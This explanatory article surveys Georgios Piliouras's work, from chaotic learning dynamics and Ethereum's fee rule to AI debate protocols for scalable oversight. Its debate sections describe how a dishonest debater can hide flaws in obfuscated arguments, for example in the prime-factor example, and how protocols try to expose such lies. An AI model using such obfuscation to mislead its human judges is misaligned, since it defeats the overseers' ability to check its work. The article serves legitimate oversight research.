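If agents respond strongly, the losses can far exceed what the price of anarchy suggests. Suppose the delay on a road is its share of traffic raised to the power $p$, and all drivers switch back and forth together between two identical roads. Everyone's delay is then 1, which is $2^p$ times the optimal delay of $(1/2)^p$ under an even split. The standard bound for equilibria in such games grows only in proportion to $p/\ln p$. Piliouras and colleagues proved that common learning rules can produce this exponential loss.

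Evidence from other researchers suggests that instability is common in large games. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) generated payoffs at random and found that the range of settings in which learning reaches a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Random payoffs are a crude model of real interactions, but the researchers did not choose them to make learning fail.

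### Ethereum's fee rule

Piliouras applied the same mathematics to a system that millions of people use. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, and since August 2021 every transaction has paid a base fee that a rule called EIP-1559 adjusts after each block. If $b_t$ is the fee, $g_t$ the size of the block and $T$ the target size, then

$$b_{t+1} = b_t\left(1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g_t - T}{T}\right).$$

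A block can hold at most twice the target, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5 per cent and an empty one lowers it by the same percentage.

Suppose each block attracts new users whose transactions would exactly fill it, and each user has a maximum fee they will pay. If these maximums are spread evenly between 180 and 220, the equilibrium fee is 200, because half the users will pay it. At a fee of 202, the block reaches 90 per cent of the target, so the rule lowers the fee to 199.5, and the fee soon settles.

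If the maximums now lie between 198 and 202, everyone pays a fee of 177.6, so the block is full and the fee rises to 199.8. Then 55 per cent of the users pay, which puts the block 10 per cent over the target, and the fee rises to 202.3. Nobody will pay that, so the fee falls to 177.0, below where it began. Li and Yorke proved that any continuous rule for updating a single number is chaotic if the number can rise twice in a row and then fall to its starting point or lower on the third step.

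*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021), by Leonardos, Monnot, Reijsbergen, Stratis Skoulakis and Piliouras, shows that sufficiently small adjustments guarantee that the fee converges, while larger ones can produce chaos in a wide range of markets. The risk of chaos is greatest when many users will pay nearly the same maximum fee, because a small change in the fee then attracts or drives away most of them at once.

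Chaos does little harm to the rule's main purpose, which is to keep the average block near the target. One full block and one empty block multiply the fee by $1.125 \times 0.875 = 0.984$, so equal numbers of each would push the fee towards zero. For the fee to stay within a range, about 53.1 per cent of blocks must be full if the rest are empty, which puts the average block 6.3 per cent above the target. Other mixtures of block sizes bring the average closer to the target. In *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022), Leonardos, Reijsbergen, Monnot and Piliouras proved that the long-run average lies between the target and about 6 per cent above it, whether or not the fee settles, though this does not guarantee that users can predict the next fee. On Ethereum, they found that the average was 2.9 per cent above the target before the network changed its method of agreeing on blocks in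 2022, and 2.0 per cent above it afterwards.

Piliouras also worked with Buterin, Reijsbergen and Leonardos on Casper, an Ethereum protocol in which participants put down deposits and vote to make blocks final. They analysed whether its rewards and penalties encourage honest voting.

### A game that defeats every rule

All these results leave open the possibility that some cleverer rule reaches equilibrium in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, also in *PNAS*, ruled this out for a broad class of rules. Their proof uses this game:

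| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top and Left form an equilibrium. Against Left, the row player also earns 1 from Bottom and can shift probability from Top to Bottom without giving the column player a reason to leave Left, so every mixture along the way is an equilibrium. At Bottom and Left, the column player can shift to Centre in the same way. Four more shifts lead through Middle and Centre, Middle and Right, and Top and Right back to Top and Left, so the equilibria form a six-sided loop.

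The theorem covers rules that are continuous and deterministic, depend only on the current strategies and never leave an equilibrium. It counts such a rule as convergent if some score falls along every path until play reaches equilibrium, and has the same value all along the loop. No such convergent rule exists, because it would have to carry the set of all possible strategies, a solid shape without holes, into a thin tube around the loop. The tube is ring-shaped, and a continuous motion cannot pull a solid shape into a ring without tearing it, just as nobody can pull a drumhead onto its rim.

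Under this definition, a rule can fail to converge even if every path ends at an equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) acknowledge in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that such rules exist for this game. They fail because tiny errors can move play along the loop to a point from which the rule sends it back across the interior, and this can repeat forever. The theorem also doesn't cover random rules. Two players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually come close to an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.

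A more serious limitation is that the game depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no games have. Milionis and colleagues showed that a convergent rule always exists in games without such ties. The rule is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it, slowing to a halt at any equilibrium on the way. They still obtained an impossibility result for approximate equilibria, which holds for a set of games that is not negligibly small. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reports that this result applies to errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. But this version requires the rule to stand still at every approximate equilibrium, which is a much stronger requirement.

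The straight-line rule is a flawed model of learning because the players must know an equilibrium before they start. Finding one is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a whole class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule for games without ties contains a hidden computation this hard. They proved versions of this for three families of rules, but the general conjecture remains open. They also showed that the usual kind of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it one step at a time, is unlikely to resolve the conjecture.

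In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose replacing equilibrium as the prediction with the set of states to which play can return if arbitrarily small errors are allowed along the way. In the 2026 paper with Biggar, they propose running replicator dynamics from a range of starting points and taking the resulting distribution of long-run behaviour as the meaning of the game. This second approach depends on one learning rule, which the impossibility theorem had avoided. Chain recurrence can also be too permissive. In matching pennies under replicator dynamics, every state can recur, so the set excludes nothing.

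## Google DeepMind: making AI debate affordable for the honest side

At Google DeepMind, Piliouras continued to study how learning agents behave and also began designing a game whose rules reward honesty. The game is a tool for scalable oversight, which means methods for judging AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but training would be far too expensive if experts had to read every contract in full.

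In AI debate, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges a small part of the dispute. Suppose debater A claims that a calculation of about a million steps gives the answer yes. Debater A gives the state of the calculation at the halfway point, debater B picks the half that contains a mistake, and they repeat this on ever smaller pieces. After 20 rounds, the human has only one step to check. A calculation of $2^{300}$ steps would take only 300 rounds, but an honest debater would have to know the halfway state of a calculation no computer could run. The 2018 theory therefore assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

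### Checking a single step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted an honest debater to be able to win with little more work than solving the problem takes. In their protocol, one debater writes out the whole calculation, the other points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time, such as whether a clause is ambiguous.

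If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task of $T$ steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to $T \log T$. The number of questions for the judge does not depend on $T$.

Debate uses two debaters because human judgement is a black box. Complexity theorists already had methods for checking a single powerful, untrusted machine, but the strongest of these require a precise description of the whole calculation, and nobody has such a description of human judgement.

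People also disagree with each other, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer at random, with some probability of yes for each question. A must state that probability at every step. The debaters then choose the answer using a random number that both help generate, so neither can control it. If B objects to a stated probability, the judge asks the oracle the same question many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's figure.

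This theorem applies only if there is a limit on how sensitive the task is to human opinion. A task is $K$-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each answer by at most some amount changes the probability of the final result by at most $K$ times that amount. Suppose a task consists of 100 questions and the result is yes only if every answer is yes. If each yes becomes 99 per cent likely instead of certain, the chance of a final yes falls to 37 per cent. $K$ is 100 for this task, but 1 for a task that picks one of the 100 questions at random and returns its answer.

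The honest side now wins at least 60 per cent of the time, which repeated debates can raise, and the number of questions grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the task. That number can still be enormous. For $K = 1$, the printed protocol sets a precision parameter $d$ to 150 and requires

$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}$$

answers to the one disputed question. It needs so many because B wins if the observed share differs from A's figure by 1/600 or more. Suppose A says that 75 per cent of raters would find a serious flaw in a medical study. The observed share must then lie between about 74.8 and 75.2 per cent. The constants are not optimised, and they differ in the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem is therefore good evidence about how the cost grows, and poor evidence about what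 a debate would cost.

A more basic restriction is that A must write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end, given enough patience. For a large piece of software, A would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The 2018 approach avoids all this writing because the debaters expand only the part in dispute. But when their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can, with little computation, build a flawed argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020 after running into it in experiments with human debaters.

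Suppose $x$ is the product of two huge primes, and A falsely claims that $x$ is prime. A divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{x}$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters can show with a quick test that $x$ is not prime, but finding the factor is far harder, so B can only guess which range contains it. If A keeps dividing the range B picks into ten, B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly five times in a row.

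*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) gives B an easier job. A, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims, but B, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A then picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. A gains if this is right and loses if it is wrong, by an amount that depends on the size of B's error.

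In the prime example, B can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then 90 per cent likely to be true, although $x$ is certainly not prime. Suppose A replies that 90 per cent is too low for one of the ranges, and the judge can settle the claim about that range directly. A gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Because A does not know where the factor is either, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

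This protection against lies also hinders an honest prover. If all ten claims were true, a dishonest B could still give the same answer, and A would gain only 0.1 by exposing it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore depends on stability, the requirement that a conclusion not flip when the probabilities of its supporting claims change slightly. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

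A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has $\rho = 10$. Suppose instead that a conclusion rests on a majority of 60 studies, and 40 are in favour. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the conclusion is certain to flip only if the 40 are wrong a quarter of the time on average, which gives $\rho = 4$. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like $\rho^d$, where $d$ is now the number of rounds. Over five rounds, $\rho^d$ is $4^5 = 1{,}024$ for the majority conclusion and $10^5 = 100{,}000$ for the one that needs every subclaim, which is no better than guessing.

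If an honest A can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, A earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever B does. If the argument is unstable, B can still make lying unprofitable, but a truthful A may also lose, so the protocol can reject correct answers.

The theorem shows that for every strategy of A there is a winning B with comparable computing power, but the bound on B's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and impractically large for a vote among 60 studies. The proof also builds B's strategy from the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it establishes that a good strategy exists without giving a way to find it.

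The main theorem of the 2025 version contained an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. They are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The error was in the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given the answers to others). The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim by itself). For example, in B's answer about the ten ranges, each claim has a marginal probability of 90 per cent, but if the first nine are true, the tenth must be false. Small errors in the marginal probabilities can therefore hide a large error in the conclusion, and the new definition accounts for such combinations.

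### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras and colleagues counted the bits that a judge must read to decide a debate. They treated the task as a circuit, a network of simple logical gates. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and debater B names one gate whose output is wrong. In a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, or about a million, naming a gate takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and A's values for that gate and its two inputs, one bit each, for a total of 23. For a circuit of $s$ gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits.

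There is little room to reduce the number of bits the judge reads. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can look at no more than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible cases. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must therefore read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Choosing bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

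These figures are much more encouraging than 20 million, but they measure something else. The judge in this paper checks logic, and the debaters again have unlimited computing power. Twenty-three bits are enough to find and check a disputed gate, but not to decide whether a contract clause is fair. The paper leaves open how many bits a judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power or the task involved human judgement.

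### Critics and rival protocols

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the second protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, an AI Alignment Forum post that Piliouras did not co-write. In the comments, Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She argued that a judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look the same from outside. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving agreed with her general assessment and said his team hoped to run more experiments with human participants. The 2026 revision keeps the title that Barnes had called a bit misleading, but claims only to mitigate the problem.

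Barnes also pointed out that stability rules out arguments in which every step must be right, such as mathematical proofs. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but $\rho$ is then so high that the protocol does little better than guessing. The revision suggests that future protocols could have a computer check the mathematical parts and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That division seems sensible, though nobody knows how many important questions fit clearly into one category or the other.

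Another reader of the post asked what happens if debater A knows where a flaw is and debater B does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power, and that the guarantee fails if A is a much stronger model. Someone else asked about judges with a systematic bias, for example in favour of optimistic claims. Irving called this a big issue that needs more work.

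*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the technical limits with a protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Piliouras is not an author, but all four authors wrote the revised prover-estimator paper with him. In the new protocol, A states which subclaims are true, and B either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case A loses, or picks a subclaim at random to debate further. If A falsely claims that 40 of 60 studies support a conclusion, at least ten of those 40 must be misreported, so a random pick from the 40 finds one at least a quarter of the time. Over five rounds of this kind, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the lie, so about 5,000 debates would catch it more than 99 per cent of the time.

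The new protocol, by Li and colleagues, gives a stronger guarantee than the prover-estimator game. It makes honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does, and the guarantee holds for every question. In the prover-estimator game, honesty is rewarded at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where A commits to a strategy first and B finds the best reply. B's winning strategy may therefore depend on A's in complicated ways, and it succeeds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that if human judgement is a black box, an honest B and the judge together need a number of questions that grows like $\rho^d$. The trouble with fragile arguments is therefore not specific to one protocol. Overcoming it would require using what the debaters know, or some structure in human judgement that the theory currently ignores.

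Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to using two debaters in *How to Avoid Debate*, because debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic. In their alternative, a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. This works if a small share of wrong answers from the oracle would not change the result, or if the oracle's answers follow a simple algebraic formula. The first condition closely resembles stability. Some condition is necessary, because other researchers have proved that no single-prover method works for every calculation that consults a black box. The first of Piliouras's debate protocols needs no such condition when judgements are fixed, since B can point to the faulty step. A second debater is therefore worth having when the result depends on a single answer, provided that the debater is honest and able to find the mistake.

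Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise the most far-reaching objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that earlier theory shows that winning strategies exist but largely ignores whether debaters can learn them through training. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's rules and find out only who won each debate. In one example, debaters who try to minimise their worst-case losses can give the wrong answer in at least a quarter of rounds on average, because A may start with a wrong answer that B never refutes and then have no reason to change it. The problem disappears if B minimises regret instead, counting only the losses it could have avoided. In a second example, even regret-minimising opponents can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

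Lechner and colleagues also found that a few wrong verdicts by the judge can cause several times that number of mistakes by the debaters. They built their examples to make learning difficult, so the results do not show that language models would fail the same way. But their objection is similar to one Piliouras had made for years against relying on equilibria. He had shown that learning agents may never settle, even in zero-sum games such as debate. The prover-estimator paper recommends training methods that converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, but leaves it to future experiments to show that language models can be trained this way.

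### Public statements on AI risk

Piliouras has said little about AI risk outside his technical papers. On his website, he writes that he studies both the capabilities and the "limitations and risks" of systems in which many intelligent agents adapt to each other. He wants this work to be firmly grounded in several fields, including game theory, economics and control theory, and to account for the details of real applications.

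Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state the purpose of the work more directly in their slides for the first debate paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They call for ways to amplify the training signal so that accurate supervision "scales to superhuman AIs", motivated by the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The slides contain no forecast of when such systems will arrive.

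Piliouras first appeared at a safety event in 2016, at the Oxford meeting on AI safety and blockchain. In April 2025 the Simons Institute and IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, ran a workshop in Berkeley. He gave a talk there on 14 April called "Scalable AI Safety via Efficient Debate Games", according to IVADO's programme, *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*. IVADO's article about the event, *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), describes the aim as keeping superintelligent language models safe and in line with human values. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, invited him to its alignment conference in London.

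His website also lists "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", a 2025 survey. The entry gives only the title, so it is not evidence of his view of any particular risk. He does not appear to have published an opinion on when advanced AI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, or how governments should regulate it.
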